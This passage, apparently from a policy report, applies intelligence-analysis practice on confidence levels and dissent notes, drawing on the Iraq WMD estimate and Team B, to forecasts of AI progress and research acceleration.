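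- **Reliability of available evidence** is the extent to which a judgment depends on evidence about the case and not on what the analyst assumed beforehand. In principle, someone could measure it by comparing the analyst's judgment with the one they would have reached by starting with no preference among the hypotheses.
- **Range of reasonable opinion** is how widely the defensible probabilities are spread now.
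- **Responsiveness to new information** is how far the probability could move by some later date, given the time and money available for further work.

The same estimate can rate differently on the three parts of confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that any estimate of the chance of war between the United States and China by 2030 relies heavily on speculation and leaves wide room for disagreement, so confidence is low by those two standards. But the estimate rates well on responsiveness, because further study is unlikely to change the figure much in time to be useful.

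The division also resolves a contradiction between these two sources. The paper from the National Intelligence University calls it nonsensical to say that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow and then claim low confidence. But CIA director Michael Hayden said something very similar to President George W. Bush in 2007 about a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, Hayden said it was of course part of a weapons program, but that he could find no plant for extracting plutonium and no work on a weapon, and concluded, "So I can only give this to you with low confidence." Bush decided not to strike, because his policy required an imminent threat.

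Hayden's statement makes sense if low confidence means that direct evidence is missing, since an analyst can be almost certain on indirect evidence. It would not make sense if low confidence meant that the judgment could easily change, because a consistent analyst's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. If someone is 97% sure, the chance that new evidence will raise their doubt from 3% to 50% or more cannot exceed 6%. Otherwise their average future doubt would be above 3%.

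### Whether people can use the distinction

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested the three parts on 223 national security professionals at the National War College in August 2016. Each participant read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a proposal to restrict air travel after a reported terrorist plot. The researchers varied the probability by 15 percentage points. They also varied whether the analysts had little or much reliable evidence, whether the analysts disagreed, and whether further investigation could substantially change the assessment. Participants then rated four statements on seven-point scales, including statements about whether to approve the action and whether to gather more information first.

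All three parts affected the answers independently of the probability, though the effect of reliable evidence on support for action narrowly missed statistical significance. Responsiveness had an effect on the choice between acting and waiting that was twice as large as its effect on any other question. When analysts said that more work could change their view, support for waiting averaged 5.2 or 5.3 whether or not they disagreed. When they said more work was unlikely to change it, support averaged 5.0 if they disagreed and 4.3 if they mostly agreed.

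In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited and paid online each answered ten forecasting questions and rated their answers on all three parts. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time. When forecasting whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election, for example, they said they had unusually good evidence and were unlikely to change their minds, but that reasonable people could disagree. The differences between questions were too consistent to be random.

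These results show that people without special training can understand the distinctions. They don't show that anyone made better decisions, and the officials were responding to short, ready-made sentences. Friedman and Zeckhauser also know of no real case in which national security officials discussed all three parts together.

### Two offices that both say 30%

A forecast's responsiveness to new evidence can change the advice even when the probability stays the same. Suppose two offices each give an AI event a 30% chance of happening before a certain deadline. Office A expects its estimate to be between 25% and 35% after another year of evidence. Office B expects a decisive test during the year and thinks its estimate is equally likely to be 5% or 55% afterward. This is consistent with its present estimate, because the average of 5% and 55% is 30%. If Office B instead thought 30% and 55%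 were equally likely, its present estimate should be 42.5%.

A government is considering safeguards that cost $2 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage if the event happened. If it has to decide today, the offices give the same advice. With a 30% chance of the event, doing nothing has an expected cost of $3 billion, so the government should pay the $2 billion.

Now suppose that it can wait a year. If it starts late, there is a 5% chance that the event will come before the safeguards are ready, which adds $0.5 billion to the expected cost, for a total of $2.5 billion.

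| Choice | Expected cost with Office A's outlook | Expected cost with Office B's outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Never start | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Wait a year, then decide | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

Nothing Office A expects to learn would make the safeguards a bad investment, so if the government waited, it would still build them, only a year later. Under Office B's outlook, half the time the probability falls to 5% and the government can skip the safeguards, accepting an expected loss of $0.5 billion. The other half of the time, it starts late at $2.5 billion. Waiting therefore costs $1.5 billion on average, $0.5 billion less than starting now.

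Office A should advise starting now and Office B should advise waiting. If the chance that the event comes before safeguards started later are ready were above 15%, Office B should also advise starting now.

Calling both offices' confidence "low" or "moderate" would hide all this. It could also lead officials to think that weak evidence is itself a reason to wait, when waiting helps only if better evidence is likely to arrive in time. The value of waiting fell during the search for Osama bin Laden. In fall 2010, President Obama asked for more intelligence on the compound in Abbottabad where bin Laden might be living. By the following spring, analysts had exhausted the practical ways to learn more, and delay increased the risk that the occupants would leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser conclude that only responsiveness had changed much between the two dates, and that this change was decisive.

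### The objection that a probability is enough

Some decision theorists would say that a probability contains all the uncertainty, so a separate statement of confidence adds nothing. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept much of this argument in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*. In 2011, officials' estimates of the chance that bin Laden was in the compound in Abbottabad ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%, and Obama found the discussion confusing. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that such a range can always be condensed into one clearer figure. For example, someone who gave equal weight to 40%, 60% and 95% would say 65%.

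The objection is correct for a decision that officials must make now and cannot revisit. In standard decision theory, a 30% chance based on careful measurement and a 30% chance based on a guess justify the same bet. Many people would rather bet on the measured chance, but most decision theorists consider that preference a mistake.

Officials can usually wait, start small or reverse course when making decisions about AI, so it helps them to know whether an adviser expects to learn something useful. The government could not tell from the 30% figure which of its two advisers did. An adviser could replace the statement of confidence with the full set of probabilities they might later assign, but that is the same information in another form.

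Officials also have to justify what they do. Bush accepted that al-Kibar was almost certainly a military site but thought the evidence was too weak to justify a strike. A government that halted the training of a new AI model would impose large costs on companies, and they could reasonably demand more justification than an official's sincere belief.

The objection is harder to answer for the range of reasonable opinion, because an official who has weighed everyone's views needs only one number to act on. The range is useful before then, when it prompts the official to ask why people differ. Obama asked why the head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95% while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60%. Morell explained that the team trusted its methods after recent successes, and that the agency's mistake about Iraq's weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. By Morell's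 account, the discussion was important in framing Obama's decision whether to strike the compound.

### Trends and benchmarks as evidence

A statement of confidence about AI timelines depends on how good the evidence is. Analysts should consider whether a measurement is relevant to the event being forecast, whether it adds anything to the other evidence, and whether its source gains from a particular answer.

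Trend extrapolation projects past growth in a measure of capability into the future. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much the result depends on the analyst's choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4.

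Suppose that AI needs four more years of progress at the old pace to reach some threshold. It would need about 1.4 years at 2.9 times that pace, 2.1 years at 1.9 times, 2.9 years at 1.4 times and 3.6 years at 1.1 times. Counting from the end of 2026, the date ranges from May 2028 to August 2030, even if the pace never changes again. The statistical interval alone gives a narrower range of 1.4 to 2.7 years because it leaves out doubts about which analysis is right, so a "95% confidence interval" is not a statement of high confidence in the intelligence sense.

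The trend also depends on data that companies control. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could claim there was a single jump and otherwise no change of pace, but that this claim becomes untenable once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

Benchmarks have their own weaknesses. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI reviewed a set of benchmarks and graded one as verified and three as flawed, but lacked enough information to judge four more. Success on a test also may not carry over to a job. Within six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Yet when Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, it concluded that they could not yet automate the organization.

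AI companies sometimes fund outside measurement. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* discloses that Google DeepMind funded the research behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and that DeepMind researchers took part in it. An analyst describing sources should mention this, though it is no reason to reject the index. Measurement may also get worse as transformative AI approaches. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

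### What companies report about their own research

The most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from the companies doing it. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its own goal of building an automated "research intern". By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025.

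These figures measure activity, and OpenAI warns that the overall pace of progress probably won't rise as fast. Its computing power had also grown, which would allow more experiments even without help from AI. Success rates are more informative, but an AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain results. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed a human to intervene at least once.

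A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on November 18. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI still described humans as central to AI development, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

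Doubling the success rate does not necessarily double the speed of research. If agents instantly did 46% of all research work and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.9 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). The real gain could be smaller, because agents take time, people have to check their work, and experiments wait for computing power. It could be larger if agents did useful work that nobody would otherwise have done.

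Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, made a vaguer claim in an interview published on November 29, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. "A major factor" could mean that AI made research a fifth faster or twice as fast, so an analyst should give the remark less weight than a measured success rate.

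Anthropic sounded more certain in public than in its private analysis. In August, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that an overall speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. The public statement may have been accurate as a best guess, but it left out how close the estimate was to two.

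Commercial interest is hard to correct for because it can bias a company's claims in different directions. A company may want investors to believe it is progressing quickly and regulators to believe it is in control, so analysts cannot simply discount every claim. They can consider who the audience was and look for independent evidence.

METR's assessment is the best such check so far. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Bot Mutiny notes that they accepted free use of the company's models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The one-sentence summary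 on Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives "around twice as quickly" and no range.

### Surveys, and counting the same evidence twice

Surveys of experts show the range of opinion but are weak evidence for a date, since a change of wording alone moved one survey's answer by 69 years. Surveys of a company's own staff have further problems. In reviewing an Anthropic risk report from February, METR (2026) found that a staff survey on the use of AI models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticized the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions, and noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. The risk report also relied substantially on non-public evidence, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"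 section* (2026).

Experts' answers are not independent of the other evidence. Mowshowitz writes that METR's report on Anthropic moved many people toward shorter timelines. An analyst who cites the report, the benchmark index behind it and the experts who read it is therefore relying mainly on one source.

Treating sources that repeat the same finding as independent can cause a large error. Suppose an analyst starts at 30%, which is odds of 3 to 7, and finds evidence strong enough to double the odds. The odds become 6 to 7, or 46%. If four independent sources each doubled the odds, they would reach 48 to 7, or 87%. If all four repeated the same finding, the right answer would still be 46%.

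The ratings below are rough judgments on the evidence available in late 2026.

| Evidence | Quality | Independence | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | Moderate for the next year or two, low beyond that | Low, because it uses benchmark scores | Indirect, through the data companies release |
| Benchmarks | Moderate for the skills tested, low for whole jobs | Moderate if outsiders run the tests | Moderate, because developers fund some of the work and can tune models to tests |
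| Company reports of research speed-up | Moderate for activity, low for the overall pace | Low without an outside assessor | High |
| Expert surveys | Moderate for the range of opinion, low for dates | Low, because experts read the same reports | Low for outside experts, high for company staff |

None of this evidence supports high confidence in a date. An office that must use an official confidence level should therefore usually write "low" for AI timelines, then answer Friedman and Zeckhauser's three questions in plain words. With hypothetical figures, the statement for the running example could read as follows.

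*We have low confidence in this judgment. We have good evidence of how AI performs on short, well-defined tasks, but little on how much it speeds up research as a whole, and companies control most of that. Informed people who have seen the same evidence could reasonably put the chance anywhere from 15% to 50%. We expect our own figure to move by about ten points over the next year, mainly in response to outside assessments of research speed at other companies.*

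## Recording dissent

A range such as 15% to 50% shows officials how far informed people differ, but not who holds which view or why. American estimates give this information in dissent notes, where a named participant records a different judgment and the reasons for it.

### How an agency enters a different view

When the agencies review a draft together, an expert who rejects a passage first tries to persuade the others. If that fails, the expert's agency may write a dissenting footnote. This account comes from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), which also quotes a 1976 essay by Sherman Kent. Kent explained that the findings belonged to the Director, whom the agency heads could not outvote. The agencies therefore do not decide an estimate by vote, though readers often count them as if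 they did.

In ICD 203, ODNI tells analysts to bring significant differences between agencies "to the attention of customers", but it doesn't prescribe a form. A good dissent note identifies the disputed sentence, names the dissenter and gives the dissenter's own probability for the same event and deadline. It explains which premise the two sides disagree on and what evidence each relies on. It also names an indicator, meaning an observable development that would show by a set date who is right.

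If one office gives an AI event a 70% chance by some deadline and another gives it 10%, analysts can report the disagreement in several ways.

| Form | What the reader sees | What the reader does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 40% | That anyone disagrees |
| Range | 10–70% | Who is at each end, and why |
| Minority report | A second document with its own conclusions | Exactly where the two documents part, unless the reader compares them |
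| Dissent note | 70%, with the other office's 10% and its reason beside it | The full argument, which needs an annex |

### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

In September 2002, shortly before Congress debated war with Iraq, four senators asked for an estimate of the country's weapons. Estimates typically took three to six months, but the National Intelligence Council circulated a draft on September 23, held one day of talks among the agencies' analysts on September 25, and got the agency heads' approval on October 1. The Council also skipped its usual panel of outside experts, and its vice chairman later told the Senate committee's staff that such a panel would have been "an amen chorus".

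The National Intelligence Estimate's *Key Judgments* (2002) began by stating that Iraq had continued its weapons programs, had chemical and biological weapons, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. A box at the end, which King entered in the Congressional Record (*Key Judgments*, 2003), gave confidence levels. The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, moderate confidence that it was likely to have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009, and low confidence in their ability to assess when Saddam Hussein would use such weapons.

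The nuclear judgment depended heavily on aluminum tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. CIA analysts thought the tubes were rotors for centrifuges that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which has the government's main nuclear expertise, thought Iraq wanted the tubes for artillery rockets. Three agencies recorded dissents in the estimate. The public version, issued on October 4, briefly mentioned only one of the dissents and named none of the dissenting agencies.

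| Dissenter | Disputed claim | Place in the estimate | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) | Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and could have a weapon within the decade | Two paragraphs after the key judgments, with a pointer in the opening paragraph | Left out |
| Energy Department | The tubes were for centrifuges | One sentence in parentheses | "Some believe", with no agency named |
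| Air Force intelligence | Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological agents | A separate point among the key judgments | Left out |
| INR | Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa | An annex on page 84, sixty pages after the claim | Neither claim nor dissent in the nuclear section |

INR's main note was good in most respects. The bureau accepted that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to get them, but it saw no "compelling case" for a comprehensive program. It listed its reasons for doubting that the tubes were for centrifuges, including the very large number of tubes, the way Iraq had tested them, and the lack of secrecy in the purchases. It also declined to predict when Iraq would have a weapon, since it would not "project a timeline for the completion of activities it does not now see happening".

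The note gave no probability and no indicator, although a suitable test existed. Iraq had copied its rocket from an Italian one, the Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's exact specifications. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of the presidential commission's 2005 report, recounts that the CIA refused in early September 2002 because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. If INR had named a comparison of the tubes with those specifications as the deciding test, the refusal would have been harder to justify.

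The Energy Department rejected the centrifuge theory but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. It relied on other purchases, the regrouping of nuclear scientists, activity at suspect sites, and the reports about African uranium, which no other agency gave much weight. The CIA and the Energy Department reached the same conclusion from different premises, and each thought part of the other's case was weak. A reader who knew only that they agreed would have thought the conclusion better supported than it was. An estimate should therefore record a dispute about an important premise even when everyone accepts the conclusion.

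### How "most agencies" misled readers

The estimate said that "most agencies" saw the tubes as compelling evidence. Four agencies did and two did not, but two of the four, the National Security Agency and the agency responsible for satellite imagery, collected intelligence and did not analyze material from every kind of source. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the agencies that did analyze every kind of source were evenly split, with the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency accepting the tubes as compelling evidence and the Energy Department and INR disagreeing.

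There were specialists on both sides, so readers could not have settled the question just by trusting specialists. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, judged the tubes poor material for rockets, which made the CIA more confident. But the center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's existing rocket. The Energy Department had published them a year earlier, and they matched the tubes exactly. A careful reader would have learned more from a dissent note that set out the measurements than from either side's credentials.

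The number of dissents also understated the disagreement. An INR analyst who disagreed with the judgment about drones did not join the Air Force's footnote, and later called this "probably an example of the speed of the process".

### What the public saw

CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), the unclassified paper that Congress and the public could read before the vote on war, said that all intelligence experts agreed that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons and that the tubes "could be used" in centrifuges. It added that most specialists thought this was the purpose, while "some" thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. The statement about agreement was accurate, because even the Energy Department accepted that the tubes could be made to work. But one of the department's analysts had thought them so poorly suited to centrifuges that "we should just give them the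 tubes" if Iraq really meant to use them that way.

The editors also removed words that identified claims as judgments. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) found that they had cut "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings, so that "We judge Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW [biological warfare] agents" became a plain statement that Iraq had them. They also dropped the box of confidence levels. Most of the changes made the agencies look surer and more united than they were, though some omissions made the public paper less alarming. For example, the editors left out a claim that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered agents.

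Officials gave the committee reasons for this. The officer in charge of the paper had told its drafters to avoid "we" because nobody had decided whose name the paper would carry, and considered the change purely stylistic. The Council also generally did not name disagreeing agencies in public documents. Iraq could use the rocket explanation as a cover story if it learned that some American experts believed it.

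The worry about a cover story was reasonable, but the Council could still have written that the agencies with full analytic staffs were evenly divided. Part of the trouble was that the paper had not begun as a summary of the estimate. Work on it started in May 2002, and in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, Prados describes a July draft that predates the estimate. A better way to publish such a text is to reproduce the declassified judgments and mark every passage missing from the public version, as an appendix from the Parliament of Australia does.

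### What the inquiries found

In its July 2004 report, the Senate committee agreed with INR that the evidence did not add up to a compelling case, and concluded that the information available before the war indicated that the tubes were for rockets. After the invasion, American investigators found no sign that Iraq had tried to rebuild a nuclear weapons program after 1991, and found that Iraq's 81-millimeter rockets best explained the tubes. The agencies had already recalled the main report on African uranium because it was based on forged documents.

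The WMD Commission traced the error to analysts who treated contrary evidence as confirmation. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, CIA analysts called this a cover story. They had underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War and did not want Iraq to fool them again. The commission concluded that the analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved".

INR came closest to the truth, but investigators found less than even the "limited effort" it described. No agency dissented on the worst errors. The estimate expressed high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and officials told the Senate committee that there was no significant dissent on the biological section. Much of that section depended on one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made up his story. A lack of dissent can mean that everyone relied on the same bad source, and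 AI forecasts that draw on the same few company reports run the same risk.

### Team B and the origin of COVID-19

A minority report gives dissenters a separate document. In 1976, CIA director George H. W. Bush let panels of outsiders write rival assessments of Soviet strategic forces using the same secret material as the government's analysts. A presidential advisory board had pressed for these assessments because it thought the NIEs played down the Soviet threat. The best-known panel, usually called Team B, was led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes and studied Soviet aims. The organizers deliberately chose members who already took a more pessimistic view than the agencies did.

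Team B fairly asked whether American analysts assumed that Soviet leaders thought as they did, but its forecasts were poor. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviets had fewer than half that many. It found no evidence that they had a working system for detecting submarines without sound, yet suggested that they might have deployed one anyway. CIA analysts made a similar mistake with Iraq when they treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment.

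The form of the exercise made these errors more likely. A panel whose members agree with one another has nobody to challenge a weak inference. Team B also wrote its own text on its own questions, so readers could not compare two probabilities for the same event. They had to choose between two accounts of the Soviet Union, and many chose the one that suited their politics.

The agencies' published split on the origin of COVID-19 was closer to a set of dissent notes. In a declassified summary from August 2021, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favored natural exposure to an infected animal, with low confidence. One agency, later identified by the government as the FBI, favored a laboratory accident with moderate confidence, and three could not decide. By 2023 the Energy Department had joined the FBI, with low confidence and for different reasons. The CIA, previously undecided,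 joined them in January 2025, also with low confidence.

Unlike the Iraq estimate, the 2021 summary attached a confidence level to each camp's view and described the evidence that could settle the question. Analysts would need to trace how the virus passed from an animal to a person, or find that a laboratory in Wuhan had handled the virus or a close relative of it before the outbreak.

The summary's weakness was its lack of probabilities. An agency that leaned toward a natural origin with low confidence could have meant 55% or 80%. Readers were left to count agencies that had seen much of the same evidence and whose views were not independent. It also combined "low confidence" and "most likely" in one sentence, which ICD 203 forbids.

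### Two offices and a misleading average

If one office gives an event a 70% chance and another gives it 10%, the average is 40%, which falls in ICD 203's range for "unlikely". That matches neither office's view, since the first thinks the event likely and the second thinks it very unlikely. An official who reads "unlikely" may put off safeguards that the first office expects the country to need.

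If someone has to name one figure and cannot tell which office is right, the average of 40% is the safer choice. Its Brier score would be 0.36 if the event happened and 0.16 if it did not, while the two offices' scores would average 0.45 and 0.25. An estimate can therefore include the average on an extra line labeled as an average, but should not translate it into a probability word.

To write the dissent note, the drafters have to find the premise that explains the gap between the two offices' forecasts. Suppose the event is AI that outperforms professionals in twenty listed occupations by the end of 2030, and the offices disagree about whether AI research can keep accelerating without a matching increase in computing power. Both would give the event an 80% chance if research can do so and a 5% chance if it cannot. The first office is 87% sure that it can, so its forecast is 0.87 × 80% +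 0.13 × 5%, or about 70%. The second office puts the chance that it can at 7%, so its forecast is 0.07 × 80% + 0.93 × 5%, or about 10%. The note could then read as follows.

*The technology office judges that there is a 70% chance that the event will have happened by the end of 2030 (likely). **The economics office dissents and puts the chance at 10% (very unlikely).***

*Both offices accept the current measurements of AI's performance. They disagree about whether AI research can keep accelerating without a matching increase in computing power. The technology office thinks it can, because AI agents are taking over more of the work each quarter. The economics office thinks it cannot, because experiments already have to wait for computing power.*

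*By December 31, 2027, an outside assessor with full access will report whether two leading companies are improving their models at least three times as fast as before AI contributed, after allowing for added computing power. If they are, the economics office expects to raise its figure to about 63%. If they are not, the technology office expects to lower its figure to about 24%.*

The last two figures depend on how decisive the test is. Here both offices put the chance of a positive finding at 95% if the technology office is right about the premise and 2% if it is wrong. The economics office starts with odds of 1 to 14 on the premise. A positive finding multiplies those odds by 95 ÷ 2, or 47.5, which makes them about 3.4 to 1, or 77%. The office's forecast then becomes 0.77 × 80% + 0.23 × 5%, or about 63%. With a weaker test, where the chances of a positive finding are 80% and 10%, the two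 forecasts stay much further apart.

| | Technology office | Economics office |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 70% | 10% |
| Decisive test, positive | 80% | 63% |
| Decisive test, negative | 24% | 5% |
| Weak test, positive | 79% | 32% |
| Weak test, negative | 49% | 6% |

Even after a positive result on the weak test, which is eight times as likely if the premise is true, one office would still call the event likely and the other unlikely. Drafters should ask both offices in advance how far each result would move them, and look for another indicator if the results would not move them far. If the offices disagree about several premises, or about the 80% and the 5%, the note should cover the premise that accounts for most of the gap and leave the rest to an annex.

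### Disagreement in published AI forecasts

The AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts before 2028. As with the two offices' average, the midpoint of 50% could be a view that no author holds.

This disagreement is much smaller than the one in the example. The odds at 65% are about 3.4 times the odds at 35%, while the odds at 70% are 21 times the odds at 10%. One strong piece of evidence could raise the lowest author's estimate to the highest, so a short note would be enough. It would name the authors at the two ends, the premise that divides them and the result they expect would bring their estimates together.

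The AI Futures Project has published separate forecasts before. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Readers could see that three months of evidence had shifted both forecasts without bringing them much closer together, which a single range for the whole group would have hidden. That evidence therefore probably did not bear on the reasons the two forecasters disagree.

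The AI Futures Project later listed strong disagreement as one of the "huge weaknesses" of its older forecasting method, which relied on METR's time horizons. A new method may avoid the disputed premise, but if it relies on another disputed premise instead, forecasters should report that dispute alongside the result.

Dissent is harder to record in the *International AI Safety Report*, because it represents more than a hundred experts and has an advisory panel nominated by over thirty governments and international bodies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. According to the 2026 edition, AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. The 2025 edition reported that some experts thought it implausible that humans would lose control of AI, some thought it likely, and others saw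 a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be so great.

Describing what "some experts" think is more honest than averaging their views, and it gives a newcomer a fair picture of the debate. But the phrase has the same fault as "some believe" in the Iraq paper. A minister cannot tell whether three people or fifty hold a view, what probability they would give it, or what would change their minds. The writers could keep their common text and invite contributors who think acceleration more likely than not to sign a note stating their probability and a development that would change their minds. They could invite contributors who expect a plateau to do the same.

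### When dissent notes fail

Many readers never reach the dissents in an intelligence estimate. An analyst from INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that many people read only the key judgments. In the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programs, INR's doubts about the claim that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa appeared sixty pages away from the claim itself. President Bush repeated a version of that claim in his State of the Union address in January 2003. A dissenting probability should therefore appear beside the main one, as in the specimen note, and have its own column in the deadline table.

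Recorded dissents can also disappear from later documents. In December 2002, CIA analysts wrote a paper whose title called it the "U.S. analysis" of Iraq's declaration to the United Nations. It went to the President without the known objections of the State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) and the Energy Department on the aluminum tubes, or INR's doubts about claims that Iraq had sought uranium. An INR analyst complained by email, but a second version a week later left them out too. Anyone who shortens or updates an AI estimate should have to carry over its dissents or state why they no longer apply.

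Some agencies dissent to protect themselves or their budgets. During the missile gap dispute around 1960, for example, the Air Force argued for higher estimates of Soviet missiles while it sought more missiles of its own. A vague dissent, such as "we cannot exclude an earlier date", lets its author claim foresight if the event comes early and avoid being proved wrong if it does not. The best protection is to require a probability in every dissent and score it the same way as the main judgment. An office that always dissents toward early dates will then have a poor record if it is usually wrong.

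Superiors may also press analysts to change a judgment. Both the Senate committee and the WMD Commission found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to alter their judgments on Iraq's weapons. Senator Jay Rockefeller did, however, criticize how officials used the intelligence. According to the Congressional Record, he told the Senate in 2008 that his committee had found that the administration "repeatedly presented intelligence as fact" when it was unsubstantiated, contradicted or nonexistent.

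A dispute in 2025 raised the question of pressure more directly. In February, the National Intelligence Council judged it unlikely that Venezuela's government was directing or enabling the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. President Trump claimed that Venezuela's government controlled the gang when he invoked the Alien Enemies Act to deport suspected members. Axios' *Scoop*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Joe Kent, chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence (DNI) Tulsi Gabbard, then asked for "some rewriting" and more analysis so that the document would not be "used against the DNI or POTUS".

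The Council finished a revised version in early April. Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* recounts that the revision had softer language but the same judgment. The revision also recorded a partial dissent by FBI analysts, who thought that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate to the United States. In May the government released the revision in response to a public records request, and within days Gabbard dismissed the Council's acting chair and his deputy.

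The government says it was removing politics from intelligence. An official in Gabbard's office told Axios that the two had lost their jobs for their "inability to remove political priorities from the workplace". The official added that Directors or their deputies normally review reports before publication, and that a more thorough review would build public trust. Three months later, ODNI's *Fact Sheet* gave a different reason, that former leaders of the Council had leaked classified information to reporters, but offered no evidence.

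Critics see this as punishment for an unwelcome finding. A former senior official told Axios that nobody wants to give the boss bad news "if the messenger is going to get shot". Another official described the flow of reports under the new approval rules as "a trickle". Just Security warns that analysts may stop writing footnotes because nobody wants to be seen dissenting, and that a document without dissents would then look like consensus.

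A Director may ask for more analysis, and it would be proper to dismiss someone for leaking secrets. But the reason Joe Kent gave in his email was political, and ICD 203 forbids analysts from shaping a judgment to serve an agenda. The main judgment survived, which counts in the system's favor, though analysts who saw what happened to the Council's leaders may be more cautious next time.

Just Security proposes that Congress require agencies to disclose significant changes that political appointees make late in the process, along with the original wording. An office forecasting AI could adopt the same rule without a law. Each participant would record a dated probability before the draft went to senior officials, and the office would keep those figures with the final text.

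## How accurate past estimates were and where they went wrong

An office that keeps its dated probabilities can later compare them with what happened, but intelligence agencies have seldom done this. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reports that the American agencies have never systematically measured the accuracy of their estimates. They grade how analysts write reports and hold inquiries after conspicuous failures, but neither practice shows how often the estimates are right. *Assessing Assessments*, an article by Hetherington and Dear, two members of Britain's armed forces, reports that those forces have no systematic record of how accurate their estimates have been either.

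Without a record of how accurate past estimates were, outsiders judge the intelligence agencies by a few well-known failures. Congress held hearings after the Arab uprisings of 2011, although the failure to foresee them may have had more to do with the region's politics than with the analysts. AI forecasters have a similar problem, since many readers remember them for the single year in a famous title.

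### The Canadian record

The best evidence comes from a Canadian government unit, the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. Alan Barnes, who directed its Middle East and Africa division, gave his analysts a fixed set of probability words, each with a number. "Very unlikely" meant 10% and "almost certain" meant 90%. The numbers stayed in the internal versions of the reports to remind analysts what the words meant, as the behavioral scientist David Mandel recounts in Policy Options.

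In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011. Two experts from outside the analysts' division determined what had happened. Of the forecasts, 94% were on the correct side of 50%.

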